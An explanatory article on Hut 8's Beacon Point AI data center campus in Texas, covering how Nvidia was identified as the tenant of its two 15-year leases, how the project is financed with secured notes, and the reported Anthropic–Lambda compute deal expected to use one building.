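# Why Nvidia became the tenant of Hut 8's Beacon Point data center campus in Texas

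## The campus, the two leases and how the tenant was identified

Beacon Point is a data center campus under construction in Nueces County, Texas, near Corpus Christi. Its developer and landlord is Hut 8, a company listed on Nasdaq and in Toronto that started as a bitcoin miner and now builds data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) and leases them out. In May and July 2026, a single company signed two 15-year leases, one for each half of the campus. Hut 8 has not named the tenant, but according to press reports it is Nvidia, which designs the chips that most large AI systems run on and that will fill the data halls at Beacon Point.

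An AI developer or cloud company usually finds a site with enough electricity, signs a lease and then buys chips to put there. At Beacon Point, Nvidia, which supplies the chips, appears to have signed the lease itself, and its accounts suggest that it does not intend to keep the lease. The tenant is the company that signs the lease and owes the rent, which need not be the company that uses the building.

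Hut 8 is small next to its presumed tenant. The rent under contract at its AI data centers totals $35.4bn, according to secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Nvidia's revenue was about $96bn in the three months to 26 July alone, based on adding the costs and gross profit in its quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026). Beacon Point's two leases account for $19.6bn of Hut 8's total, or 55%. The total also includes the 18-year, $7.2bn lease with an unnamed developer of frontier AI models that Hut 8 disclosed on 1 December 2026. That lease is separate from Beacon Point, which had no capacity left to let by then.

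### The site

The campus covers 525 acres according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is the mystery tenant behind Hut 8’s $50bn Texas data centre*, or about 521 according to Hut 8 (2026), which gave that figure when it sold bonds in June. The electricity supply matters much more than the acreage. Hut 8 has an interconnection agreement with AEP Texas, the utility that runs the local power lines, to receive 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

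Only part of that power reaches the computers. Utility capacity is everything the site can draw from the grid, including power for cooling and losses. IT capacity is the power available to the computers, and the leases are written in IT capacity. At Beacon Point, 500 MW of utility capacity supports 352 MW of IT capacity, so the full 1,000 MW supports 704 MW. The first lease therefore took half the campus and left room for one more of the same size. In May, The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease* incorrectly put the remaining capacity at about 650 MW, which is the result of subtracting 352 MW of IT capacity from 1,000 MW of utility capacity.

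When Hut 8 bought the site, its intended customer was American Bitcoin, an affiliated mining company. On the August earnings call (Hut 8, 2026), chief executive Asher Genoot said the company had planned for bitcoin because it was unsure whether the location met the requirements of AI work. As demand for AI computing grew, he said, location became closer to a preference than a requirement. No mine ever operated at the site. Genoot stressed to investors that Hut 8's first two AI campuses, Beacon Point and the earlier River Bend, were new sites and not converted mines.

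Hut 8 changed the plans again after the switch to AI. It had scoped the first building for 224 MW of IT capacity, which suited the chips then on the market, but then redesigned the building to follow DSX, Nvidia's reference design. Rajan and Mukherjee of Reuters describe DSX as an architecture for designing, building and running large AI data centers that combines Nvidia's technology with equipment from partner companies. DSX allows much more power in each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. The redesigned building has 352 MW of IT capacity, 57% more, on the same land and with the same utility connection.

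### Two leases, eleven weeks apart

Hut 8 (2026) announced the first lease on 6 May. It covers the first building's 352 MW and is worth $9.8bn over a base term of 15 years, the period for which the tenant has committed to pay rent. The tenant may then extend the lease three times, by five years each time. If it uses all three options, the lease lasts 30 years and brings in about $25.1bn.

Under the triple-net lease, the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Hut 8 expects to bear almost none of the building's running costs, so it forecasts that the lease will contribute $9.8bn of net operating income over the base term, the same figure as the rent. That measure excludes depreciation and head-office expenses, so profit would be considerably lower. Hut 8 provides roughly what the industry calls land, power and shell in return for the rent, meaning the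 site, its electricity supply and the building. The tenant's side installs the computers.

Hut 8 disclosed only that the tenant was a "high-investment-grade company". Investment grade means a credit rating high enough that lenders consider default unlikely. Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reported the same day that Hut 8 declined to give more detail.

The second lease followed on 20 July. Hut 8 (2026) described it as a deal with the same tenant on substantially the same terms, with another 352 MW, another $9.8bn over 15 years and the same three options. It brought the tenant's total to 704 MW and used up the remaining utility capacity. Much of the later coverage starts with the July announcement, where the largest number in the story, $50.2bn, first appeared. The Next Web wrote at the end of July that the tenant had been a mystery for the better part of a fortnight,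 but its identity had been unknown for nearly twelve weeks. Hut 8 had already borrowed $4.25bn in June to construct the first building.

Quartz presented the 57% gain in capacity as the reason the tenant leased more. Hut 8 said only that it had designed the campus around the tenant's changing requirements, including the move to DSX, and that the tenant had then doubled its capacity. The tenant may simply have wanted more power at a site where the grid connection was already secure.

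Hut 8 expects the site to receive its first electricity in the first quarter of 2027. The first data hall of the first building is due in the third quarter of 2027, and the first hall of the second building in the second quarter of 2028. The first building has six halls, averaging a little under 60 MW each, and Hut 8's announcements give no dates for the other five.

The Next Web called the 2027 date aggressive when the first lease was announced. In July, Hut 8 reported that it had begun preparing the site and bought the equipment with the longest lead times, and that first power was still on schedule. On the August call, Hut 8's head of investor relations raised with Genoot the concern that the company has never delivered projects of this size on this timetable. Genoot answered that finishing River Bend and Beacon Point on time was the company's "number one priority". No known announcement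 has changed the dates since.

### What the rent comes to

Hut 8 has not published the rent for any single year, but the terms are enough to work it out. The base rent rises by 3% a year. If R is the first year's rent, the total over 15 years is

R × (1.03^15 − 1) / 0.03, or about 18.6 × R.

Setting that equal to $9.8bn gives a first-year rent of about $527m per lease. By the fifteenth year it has grown to about $797m. The average is $653m, which agrees with the $655m a year that Hut 8 quotes. (The calculation assumes that the tenant pays for the whole building from the first day and gets no rent-free months. Neither is certain.)

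The first-year rent of $527m for 352 MW works out to $1.5m per megawatt of IT capacity, or about $125 per kilowatt per month, the usual unit for data center rents. At that rate, the extra 128 MW from the redesign to Nvidia's specification brings the landlord about $190m in the first year. The first year's rent for both leases together is about $1.05bn, roughly equal to Nvidia's average daily revenue in the July quarter.

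The $50.2bn comes from applying the same formula over 30 years. The multiplier is then 47.6 instead of 18.6, and 47.6 times $527m is $25.1bn per lease, or $50.2bn for both. So the headline number assumes that the tenant takes up all three options on both buildings and that the 3% increases continue throughout. The December lease supports this reading of how Hut 8 calculates its maximums. It also has a 3% escalator, with an 18-year base term and two ten-year options, and the same method gives $21.3bn over 38 years, which matches the maximum that secwatch.observer reports.

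The option years account for $30.6bn of the $50.2bn, or more than 60%, because the rent compounds. By year 30 the rent on each building would be about $1.24bn, well over twice the starting rent. The options belong to the tenant, which can leave the first building in 2042 and the second in 2043. It will presumably do so if 15-year-old data centers are then worth less than the formula price. If they are worth more, it would keep them at that price. Hut 8 can count on only the remaining $19.6bn, provided that it delivers the buildings and the tenant pays.

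The rent at Beacon Point may already look low. By the same calculation, the December lease starts at about $1.54m a year per megawatt of utility capacity, against $1.05m at Beacon Point. The two leases are not quite comparable, because the December customer is getting a site that already has power, with completion due in the second quarter of 2027, and the rent may cover a different amount of building work. Still, the December rent is nearly 50% higher, which suggests that the Beacon Point tenant did not overpay by the standards of late 2026.

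In July, Hut 8 put the base-term value of all its AI leases at $26.6bn. By December the total was $35.4bn, of which $7.2bn was new. That leaves $28.2bn for the older leases, about $1.6bn more than in July on the same utility capacity. They seem to have grown in value for no obvious reason, though the increase may not be at Beacon Point.

### Naming the tenant

Before any newspaper named Nvidia, Hut 8 specified in its June bond announcement that the tenant had a credit rating of AA− or higher. This excludes nearly every company that rents data centers, including the smaller cloud companies that have driven much of the demand, but Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon also qualify. Hut 8 describes all its AI capacity as leased to investment-grade companies or "backstopped" by them, meaning that they promise to pay part of another company's obligations if it defaults. The announcement shows that at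 Beacon Point the highly rated company is the tenant itself.

The DSX design also suggested that Nvidia was the tenant, but only weakly, because Nvidia promotes DSX to the whole industry and any large buyer of its chips might want a building that follows it. In hindsight, it is odd that the May announcement names Nvidia as "technology partner" a few paragraphs away from its mention of the confidential tenant.

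On 28 July, the Financial Times reported that the tenant was Nvidia, citing five people familiar with the deal. It said Nvidia could sublease the property to "neoclouds", cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips and are among Nvidia's customers. Under a sublease, Nvidia would rent the space to another company but would still have to pay rent to the landlord. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Hut 8 did not respond to Reuters, and an Nvidia spokesperson commented on working with partners on DSX without confirming or denying the report. On 31 August, the Wall Street Journal also identified Nvidia as the tenant.

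Many other outlets carried the story in July, but they were repeating the Financial Times and add nothing to its five sources. Some also described the tenant imprecisely. The Next Web attributed the phrase "unnamed, investment-grade hyperscaler" to Hut 8's filings. A hyperscaler is a giant cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, and Nvidia is not one, so the word would have misled anyone who took it literally. Hut 8's announcements of the two leases call the tenant a company, and use "hyperscale" for the computing work and the kind of lease.

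Nvidia's accounts provide the best evidence that does not depend on anonymous sources. In the notes to its report for the quarter to 26 July, published after the Financial Times story, Nvidia lists $20bn of data center leases "not commenced for third party". A signed lease commences when the building becomes available to the tenant. Until then, the tenant describes the commitment in the notes but does not record it as a liability on the balance sheet. Nvidia says these leases last about fifteen years and expects them to start between fiscal 2028 and fiscal 2029, depending on construction. It expects to "reassign" them to third parties. In an assignment, unlike a sublease, a new tenant takes over the lease. Nvidia separately reports another $25bn of future leases, mainly for its own engineering and testing.

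The leases' base-term value of $19.6bn rounds to $20bn. The base term is the right figure to compare because Nvidia would have no commitment to pay for options it has not taken up. The length also matches, as do the dates when converted to Nvidia's fiscal years, which end on the last Sunday of January. Fiscal 2028 runs from February 2027 to January 2028, so it includes the third quarter of 2027, when the first hall is due. The second quarter of 2028 falls in fiscal 2029. Hut 8 also announced both leases during the quarter that the report covers, the second six days before the quarter ended.

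Nvidia breaks the $20bn down by year, so each year can be checked separately. The middle column below shows the rent worked out above, with each building's rent starting halfway through the quarter in which its first hall is due.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Beacon Point rent (estimate) | Nvidia's third-party leases |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $0.2bn | none shown |
| 2029 | $0.9bn | $1bn |
| 2030 | $1.1bn | $1bn |
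| 2031 | $1.1bn | $1bn |
| 2032 and after | $16.2bn | $17bn |
| Total | $19.6bn | $20bn |

Nvidia rounds to the nearest billion, so the only difference that rounding can't explain is in the last period, and it is small. It would disappear if rent began on average three or four months later than the estimate assumes, which is likely enough because the halls in each building will probably open one after another.

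All this is inference, because Nvidia names neither Hut 8 nor Texas in the passage and refers to leases in the plural without saying how many or where. A company of its size could have signed other 15-year leases with similar dates. But if Nvidia is the tenant at Beacon Point and classes the leases as meant for third parties, they account for almost the entire line, leaving less than $1bn for anything else. It is hard to believe that the match is a coincidence, because Nvidia would have to have taken on different leases with the same total, length and timing, and five people would have to have misinformed the Financial Times about Beacon Point.

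In May Hut 8 wrote that the tenant "will deploy dedicated compute infrastructure at the campus", which sounds like a company installing its own machines, but Nvidia expects to pass its leases on. Hut 8 may have been using "tenant" loosely for whoever ends up in the building, or Nvidia's plans may have changed between May and July. Nvidia may also intend to install the computers and let someone else run them. The public documents do not show which explanation is correct.

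As of early December 2026, neither company is known to have confirmed the identification. On the August call, after the Financial Times report, Genoot still spoke only of "investment-grade anchored counterparties". The Next Web guesses that the lease requires Hut 8 to keep the name secret, since a landlord would normally want to advertise such a tenant. That is plausible, because Hut 8 does not keep every customer secret. In the May announcement, where it withheld the Beacon Point tenant's name, it also mentioned in a footnote that a company called Fluidstack holds expansion rights under the River Bend lease.

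## How the tenant's credit pays for construction

The tenant's credit rating was the main reason to lend money for Beacon Point. Hut 8's existing business could not have carried the debt. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $74.9m, nearly all of it from computing services, according to Insider Monkey's *Hut 8 (HUT) Has $26.6B in Leases, but Where Is the Revenue?*. Interest on the bonds for the first building alone comes to about $65m a quarter.

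### From a lease to a bond

Hut 8 uses project finance, in which lenders rely for repayment on the income of one project rather than on the company that sponsors it. Hut 8 put the first building into a subsidiary, Beacon Point DC LLC. Until the building exists, the subsidiary's most valuable asset is the lease, in which a very creditworthy tenant promises to pay $9.8bn over 15 years.

Lenders work out how much they can safely lend against the tenant's promise to pay rent. The amount depends on how likely the tenant is to pay and how much of the rent is left after running costs. Under a triple-net lease, almost all of it is left because the tenant covers most of those costs. Once the building is open, the rent therefore resembles the payments on a long-term bond issued by the tenant.

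The project company sells its own bonds to investors and uses the cash to pay the builder. Once the tenant starts paying, the project company uses the rent to pay interest and repay the bonds, and Hut 8 keeps the remainder. If all goes to plan, Hut 8 will own the building free of this debt by the end of 2042, having put in little of its own money.

Hut 8 could instead have borrowed at the parent company or sold new shares, but it expects to issue no shares for this building. Its market value was about C$20bn on the day it priced the bonds, so raising US$4.25bn from shareholders would have meant issuing stock worth more than a fifth of the company.

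### The notes of June 2026

On 4 June, Hut 8 priced $4.25bn of senior secured notes with a coupon of 6.129%, and the sale closed five days later (Hut 8, 2026). The project company pays interest every six months from November 2026. From 30 May 2030 it also repays principal, in 26 semiannual installments ending when the notes mature on 30 November 2042. These installments repay all of the principal (the notes are "fully amortizing"), so the project company will not need to refinance in 2042, when the tenant may be leaving.

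The noteholders have a first claim on almost everything the project company owns. They also hold a pledge over its shares, so they could take over the whole business in a default instead of seizing its assets one at a time. The notes are non-recourse to Hut 8, so the holders could not pursue the parent company or its other sites for any shortfall.

Moody's rated the notes Baa2, the second-lowest investment-grade rating and at least five steps below the tenant's own rating of AA− or higher. Investors are therefore relying on more than the tenant's credit. They depend on Hut 8 and its contractors until the building is finished, and even afterwards their claim is on a project company with one building and one customer.

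Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Hut 8, counts the notes among the largest "high yield" offerings in digital infrastructure. These notes are not rated below investment grade, though, which is what "high yield" usually means.

Hut 8 did not say in its announcements what share of the building's cost the notes cover, but it is probably very high. Hut 8 called the project "fully funded at the project level". It sold similar notes in April to build River Bend, its Louisiana campus, and Milbank puts that loan at 95% of the cost. If the same share applied at Beacon Point, the first building would cost about $4.5bn, or $12.7m per megawatt of IT capacity. This estimate is rough because the notes also pay for a substation, fees and reserves for future debt payments. The figure of about $8.5bn per phase on Hut 8's *Data Centers* page is not comparable because it includes the computers.

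The financing of the second building is less clear. When Hut 8 announced the second lease in July, it listed only the first phase as financed. It also said it might buy back up to 5% of its shares over the following year, which suggests that it did not plan to raise construction money from shareholders. In its November results, Hut 8 (2026) reported that it had expanded its "committed, non-dilutive funding capacity", meaning money that does not require new shares. Some of that may be for the second building. Since the two leases have nearly the same terms, a second issue of about the same size is a reasonable guess, but investors would also have to accept a second construction project for the same tenant on the same site.

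### Whether the rent covers the debt

Lenders judge a loan like this by its debt service coverage ratio, which is the project's income divided by the interest and principal due in the same period. A ratio of 1.0 means every dollar of income goes to lenders.

Interest on the full $4.25bn is about $260m a year. The lease's average net operating income of $655m is about 2.5 times as much. That flatters the project, because the principal has to come out of the rent as well. If the 26 installments are set so that interest and principal together stay level, as in an ordinary mortgage, each half-yearly payment is

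$4.25bn × 0.030645 / (1 − 1.030645^−26), or about $240m,

where 0.030645 is half the annual coupon. That makes about $479m a year. The rent also starts well below its average, so the early years are tighter.

| Period | Income | Debt payments | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full year of rent (interest only) | $527m | $260m | 2.0 |
| 2030, when repayments begin | $565m | $479m | 1.18 |
| Average over the lease | $655m | $479m | 1.37 |
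| 2041, the last full year | $783m | $479m | 1.63 |

These figures assume that the whole building earns rent from the middle of the third quarter of 2027, when the first hall is due. Actual repayments may rise with the rent, in which case coverage would stay near 1.35 from 2030 onward and would no longer be thin in the first years.

In either case the margin is comfortable compared with similar deals. The rating agency KBRA rated $14bn of notes for a Michigan data center project BBB, equivalent to Baa2, with average coverage of only 1.14. Margins this thin would be alarming for a hotel or an office block, where income moves with the market. Much less can vary under a triple-net lease with a fixed rent, so the tenant's ability to pay matters more than the size of the margin.

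The project company pays about $7.1bn on the notes over their life, of which $2.9bn is interest. About $250m of the interest is due before the first hall opens, and the reserves presumably cover it. The rest of the $7.1bn comes out of the $9.8bn of rent, which leaves Hut 8 with about $2.9bn over 15 years, before tax and head-office costs. Most of that comes in the later years, because the rent rises while the debt payments probably stay closer to level.

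A 15-year lease that began in August 2027 would end in August 2042, three months before the last payment on the notes. Rent from halls that open later may continue past that date, or the reserves may cover the final payment. Otherwise, that payment would depend on a renewal, a new tenant or cash the project company had kept.

### What a weaker credit would cost

River Bend is the closest comparison, because the developer is the same and the two bond sales were about six weeks apart. Its direct customer is Fluidstack, and Google backs part of the obligations. S&P and Fitch rated the River Bend notes BBB−, the lowest investment grade and one step below Beacon Point's. TheEnergyMag's *Hut 8 Raises $3.25 Billion Debt at 6.192%* (2026) gives a coupon almost the same as Beacon Point's, but US government bond yields had risen between the two sales. Investors charged 1.65 percentage points above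 those yields at Beacon Point and 1.85 at River Bend. On $4.25bn, the difference of 0.2 points comes to $8.5m a year. The rating may not explain the whole difference, since investors had also seen Hut 8 complete one such sale by June.

A credit rating one step lower therefore adds little to borrowing costs if it is still investment grade. Falling below investment grade is likely to add far more, because many insurers and pension funds can hold little or no high-yield, or "junk", debt. TheEnergyMag reports that many bitcoin miners have turned to the high-yield market to pay for AI data centers. Hut 8 would probably have had to do the same if its tenant had been a young cloud company with no one backing its lease.

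Suppose, for illustration, that the notes had been junk-rated and carried an interest rate two percentage points higher, at 8.129%, on the same repayment schedule. Interest would start at $345m a year instead of $260m. Level payments from 2030 would be $536m a year, and coverage that year would fall from 1.18 to about 1.05, leaving almost nothing for an unexpected bill. The extra interest over the life of the notes would be about $1bn, roughly a third of what Hut 8 otherwise stands to keep.

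Lenders would probably reject that coverage and lend less. To bring coverage back to 1.18 at the higher rate, the project company could borrow only about $3.8bn, so Hut 8 would have to find another $450m itself, six times its second-quarter revenue. A junk-rated borrower may also have to accept notes that fall due long before the rent has repaid them, and then refinance at the market rate at the time.

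The tenant may have received some of this saving as lower rent. If the customer in the more expensive December lease has weaker credit, its rent could be higher partly because borrowing against its promise to pay costs more.

### What happens if the building is late

The tenant's credit rating reduces the lenders' risk that it cannot pay the rent, but not the risk that the building is finished late. If the whole first building opened a month late, the project company would go without about $44m of rent and still have to pay about $22m of interest on time. It might recover the rent at the end of the lease if the 15 years run from the actual opening.

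The first repayment of principal on the notes is due more than two and a half years after the first hall, so Beacon Point could open a year late and still be earning rent well before that payment. Until rent began, it would need enough in reserve to pay the interest, and Hut 8 did not give the size of the reserves when it announced the notes. At River Bend, repayments start in May 2028, only about a year after the first building is due in the second quarter of 2027.

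Stock analysts seem to expect little delay. Verma and Mohanty (2026) report a consensus forecast that Hut 8's data center revenue will rise from $5m in 2026 to $239m in 2027 and $1.2bn in 2028. On the rent estimates above, Beacon Point would bring in about $860m in 2028 if both buildings earned full rent from the dates when their first halls are due. That leaves about $340m for River Bend, which Hut 8 expects to average around $440m a year. Hut 8 would struggle to reach the forecast unless both campuses opened roughly on time.

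Power is a separate risk, since the tenant cannot use a finished building without electricity. The agreement with AEP Texas secures the capacity, but the project company must also build the on-site substation. Hut 8 also lists limits on transmission and generation among the risks to the campus.

Much of the cost risk depends on the construction contract. King & Spalding (2026), the law firm that negotiated it for Hut 8, describes a multi-billion-dollar agreement with Jacobs, an engineering company, for the first phase. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, works alongside Jacobs on the critical systems. At River Bend, the builder works under a guaranteed maximum price and normally bears any cost above it, unless the customer has changed the design. If Jacobs accepted a similar ceiling at Beacon Point, it would bear most of an ordinary overrun, but neither Hut 8 nor its lawyers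 have announced whether it did. A customer's own changes can alter the work, as they did when Hut 8 redesigned the first building, though that was before it sold the notes.

The Michigan notes also carry a guaranty from the developer's parent company that the project will be completed. Hut 8 mentions no similar guaranty for Beacon Point in its announcements, and stresses that it, as the parent company, owes none of the debt. If the money ran out before the building was finished, Hut 8 could either add more or let the noteholders take over. It would have strong reasons to add more, because it stands to earn $2.9bn and wants to finance other sites the same way.

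Hut 8 may be as short of management time as it is of money, because River Bend and the site it leased in December are both due in the second quarter of 2027, just before Beacon Point's first hall. A Hut 8 affiliate will build the December site, according to secwatch.observer, so there will be no outside contractor to share any losses there.

The worst outcome for lenders would be a delay long enough for the tenant to cancel. Hut 8 has not announced whether the Beacon Point tenant has that right, or how long the delay would have to be. Lenders did consider the possibility at River Bend. According to Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) on those notes, the project company must offer to buy them back at face value after certain terminations of the lease. The terms also limit changes to the lease and the guarantee behind it. But a project company that has just lost its only tenant is unlikely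 to have billions of dollars in cash, so the noteholders' real protection would be a partly built data center with a large grid connection. They could try to lease it to someone else, and in the present market they might well succeed. Beacon Point's terms may differ, since Hut 8's finance chief said that each deal was negotiated afresh.

Even if the building is delivered on time, the notes could come to depend on a different company's credit. Hut 8 gave the tenant's rating only as of the date of the notes, and Nvidia expects to reassign its third-party leases. In the Michigan project, the tenant may sublet, and under some conditions it may assign the lease without the landlord's consent. If Nvidia assigns the Beacon Point leases but remains liable for the rent, the noteholders lose little. If the assignment releases Nvidia, they will depend on the company that replaces it.

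## Who is expected to use the computing power

In July the Financial Times wrote that Nvidia could sublease the space at Beacon Point to neoclouds. On 31 August the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had agreed to spend $35bn over six years on computing from Lambda, a California neocloud that rents out Nvidia chips. According to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic's $35B Lambda Deal Connects Nvidia to Hut 8*, the agreement covers about 350 MW at the site Hut 8 is developing in Nueces County. Each of the two Beacon Point buildings has 352 MW of IT capacity, so the deal would fill one and leave the other without a known user.

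Neither Anthropic nor Lambda had announced the deal when the reports appeared, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to Turner, in *Anthropic Strikes $35bn Lambda Compute Deal*. The Journal relied on people familiar with the transaction. Reuters had a source for the price and the capacity, Verdict reports, though the two newsrooms may have spoken to the same person. Lambda's order book gives some further support. Its backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted for and Lambda has yet to earn, rose from $15bn in June to $50bn in September, according to 金融界's *出租算力的Lambda积压订单增至500亿美元，投前估值145亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The increase is exactly $35bn. (That would prove little if someone had simply added the press figure to the June total.)

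The reports do not identify which building Anthropic would use. It would presumably want the first, because that building's first hall is due three quarters earlier than the second building's. Anthropic's six years would then run from late 2027 to about late 2033.

### The chain from Hut 8 to Anthropic

For one building, the payments between the four companies look like this:

| Who pays | Who receives | For what | How much | For how long |
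|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hut 8 | The building and its power connection | $9.8bn | 15 years |
| Lambda | Nvidia | Access to the building | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Lambda | Nvidia | Chips and networking | Undisclosed, perhaps $14bn to $20bn | Bought outright |
| Anthropic | Lambda | Computing capacity | $35bn | Six years |

As The Energy Mag warns, adding these sums together makes no sense. Anthropic's payments have to cover what Lambda owes Nvidia, and Lambda's payments for the building are presumably meant to cover Nvidia's rent. Hut 8's $19.6bn in rent is for both buildings, and the space Anthropic would use accounts for half of it. Several reports present the full amount as a single lease alongside the $35bn.

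Less is known about the arrangement between Nvidia and Lambda than about the others. If Nvidia assigns the lease to Lambda, as it plans to do with its third-party leases, Lambda will pay Hut 8 directly and the second row of the table will no longer apply. If Nvidia sublets, it can charge Lambda more rent than it pays, less, or the same amount.

Nvidia might also take a share of what Lambda earns, though no public information connects Nvidia's revenue-sharing scheme with Beacon Point. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, chief financial officer Colette Kress described the scheme, in which Nvidia promises to pay for part of a neocloud's capacity, whether or not anyone uses it, and in return receives part of the neocloud's revenue above that guaranteed amount. Nvidia paused the scheme in late August over internal antitrust concerns, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has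 signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026).

Lambda also has to fill the building with computers. Kress put Nvidia's revenue opportunity at about $40bn per gigawatt for Vera Rubin, the generation of chips that Nvidia began shipping in August, up from $25bn for the previous generation, Blackwell. At the newer rate, the building's 352 MW of IT capacity would take about $14bn of Nvidia equipment. Nvidia did not specify on the call whether its gigawatts are IT capacity or utility capacity. If they are utility capacity, the building counts as 500 MW and the equipment would cost $20bn. Hut 8's website gives a figure of $8.5bn per phase, which implies roughly $4bn for computers. That looks much too low for current chips.

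Anthropic, the final customer, rents the machines from Lambda, which has to keep them running. Anthropic owns neither the machines nor the building.

### Whether Nvidia or Lambda holds the lease

The Journal reported that Nvidia would hold the lease. The Energy Mag, Turner and Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $35 Billion Lambda Cloud Deal* repeat this report, so they don't independently confirm it. The Next Web instead reports that Lambda holds the lease and Nvidia has a separate arrangement with Hut 8 to secure the capacity.

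The Journal's version is much more likely to describe the lease Hut 8 signed. Hut 8's tenant has a credit rating of AA− or higher, while Lambda is a private company that borrows in the leveraged loan market, which mostly serves borrowers rated below investment grade. The Financial Times had five sources for Nvidia being the tenant. The Next Web was relaying the Journal and Reuters, said it had not verified their report, and in July had itself named Nvidia as the tenant.

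The two accounts may still be compatible. If Nvidia rents from Hut 8 and sublets to Lambda, both companies hold a lease on the same building, and Nvidia's "separate arrangement" is its lease from Hut 8. Or Nvidia may keep the lease during construction and assign it to Lambda when the building opens. That would better fit Nvidia's plan to reassign its leases, and the Journal's report would then be correct only until Lambda took over the lease.

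### Lambda and its ties to Nvidia

Twin brothers Stephen and Michael Balaban founded Lambda in 2012 to do AI research. Around 2015 they had an app, DreamScope, that turned photographs into imitation paintings. It drew about a million users, and the computing needed to process their pictures became a strain, 金融界 writes. Lambda now builds and rents out clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

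Lambda is small for a deal of this size. It expects revenue of more than $1.5bn in 2026, according to 金融界's *AI算力资本战再升级!英伟达系“新云”Lambda拟融资30亿美元* (2026), while Anthropic's contract averages $5.8bn a year, nearly four times as much. Lambda has to buy the chips first, but its customers pay over several years. By October it was planning to list its shares in 2027 and to raise up to $4bn in a round led by the investment firms Blackstone and Coatue, at a valuation of $14.5bn before the new money. Even the full $4bn would pay for less than a third of the Nvidia equipment in one Beacon Point building, so Lambda will probably have to borrow most of the cost.

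The Energy Mag reports that Nvidia took part in Lambda's $480m funding round in February 2025, and 金融界 lists Nvidia's venture arm among Lambda's backers. Neither gives the size of the stake. Dina (2026) reports in *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor* that Lambda uses only Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia sells more chips whenever Lambda expands.

Nvidia also became Lambda's largest customer in September 2025, when it agreed to rent back some of the chips it had sold to the company. It would pay $1.3bn over four years for 10,000 chips and another $200m for 8,000 more. Sacra's *Lambda hosts 18,000 GPUs for NVIDIA* says the chips were for Nvidia's own researchers.

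Judging by the price, the 18,000 units are probably GPUs, as Sacra calls them, rather than servers, as Dina does. The larger contract comes to $3.71 per unit per hour, a believable price for one modern GPU. A server usually holds several GPUs, and at eight per server, Nvidia would be paying about 46 cents an hour for each, which seems too low.

On 10 August, just before the Anthropic deal became public, Lambda began selling a $917m loan to pay for GPUs and other infrastructure under a contract with Nvidia. Lenders had already placed orders for almost $2bn. At $40bn per gigawatt, $917m buys equipment for only about 23 MW, so this loan can't be paying for a building at Beacon Point.

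Nvidia pays Lambda for computing under the 2025 deal, but at Beacon Point Lambda will pay Nvidia for chips and probably for the space.

### What Anthropic pays for a megawatt

Spread evenly, $35bn over six years is $5.83bn a year. The price per megawatt is therefore

$5.83bn / 350 = about $16.7m a year.

Nvidia's rent starts at $1.5m per megawatt, 9% of what Anthropic pays per megawatt. With annual increases, the rent on one building totals $3.4bn over the first six years, just under 10% of what Anthropic pays. If the rent doubled and Lambda passed on the whole increase, Anthropic's bill would rise by only about a tenth.

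Each month that the whole building is late postpones about $486m of Lambda's revenue, eleven times the rent for that month, so delay matters much more to Lambda than the rent does. This helps to explain why a site with a secure grid connection is worth so much to companies further down the supply chain, even though the landlord collects only a small part of the money.

The $16.7m figure is based on Anthropic having the full 350 MW for all six years. If the contract ends on a fixed date and the average hall opens six months after the first, Anthropic gets the equivalent of five and a half years of full use, and the price rises to about $18.2m.

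The price per chip can also be estimated from Portsmouth, a campus Nvidia has secured for OpenAI, where it expects about 1.5 million GPUs to fit in 4.25 GW. At that density, 350 MW holds about 124,000 GPUs, and Anthropic would pay $5.39 per GPU per hour. If the 4.25 GW is utility capacity, the comparable figure for the building is 500 MW, which gives 176,000 GPUs at $3.77 an hour each. Anthropic would therefore pay between about the same as Nvidia paid Lambda in 2025 and 45% more, for chips at least one generation newer.

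Anthropic's other contracts are hard to compare with this one. The Next Web reports that Anthropic will spend more than $100bn with Amazon over ten years for 5 GW of capacity. That would be only $2m per megawatt a year if all the capacity were available from the start, but Amazon will presumably add it gradually, and much of it will run on Amazon's own chips.

Whether $16.7m is a good price for Lambda depends mainly on what the computers cost. The table below shows where the $35bn might go under both interpretations of Nvidia's gigawatt figure.

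| Over six years | If Nvidia means IT capacity (352 MW) | If Nvidia means utility capacity (500 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia equipment | $14.1bn | $20.0bn |
| Other equipment | $2.5bn | $5.5bn |
| Interest | $5.0bn | $7.6bn |
| Rent | $3.4bn | $3.4bn |
| Electricity | $1.3bn | $1.3bn |
| Left over | $8.7bn | −$2.8bn |

The figure for other equipment comes from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. On the August call he said a gigawatt costs about $60bn in total, which leaves $20bn for everything Nvidia does not sell. From that, the table subtracts the roughly $4.5bn that Hut 8's building probably costs. The table also assumes that Lambda borrows the full price of the equipment at 8% and repays it in equal installments over six years, that electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour, and that Lambda pays the same rent as Nvidia. It leaves out staff, repairs, property tax and insurance.

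These inputs are rough, and the result ranges from a healthy profit to a loss. Lambda knows its own costs and is unlikely to have signed such a large contract expecting to lose money, so the actual result is probably closer to the first column. But Lambda may also be counting on renting out the machines after Anthropic's contract ends, when they would be six years old and competing with several newer generations of chips.

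### Who might take the other 352 MW

As of early December 2026, no known report names a user for the second building. The obvious possibilities are Nvidia's own researchers, a neocloud serving another customer, and Anthropic again.

Nvidia does need data centers for its own use. In January 2026, before it signed either Beacon Point lease, it already had $22.7bn of leases that had not yet begun, mainly for research and development, according to its annual report on edgar.tools. By July the comparable figure was $25bn, and Nvidia listed $20bn of leases for third parties separately. One Beacon Point lease is worth $9.8bn. If the second building were for Nvidia's own use, the $25bn should include its lease, but that total had risen by only $2.3bn in six months.

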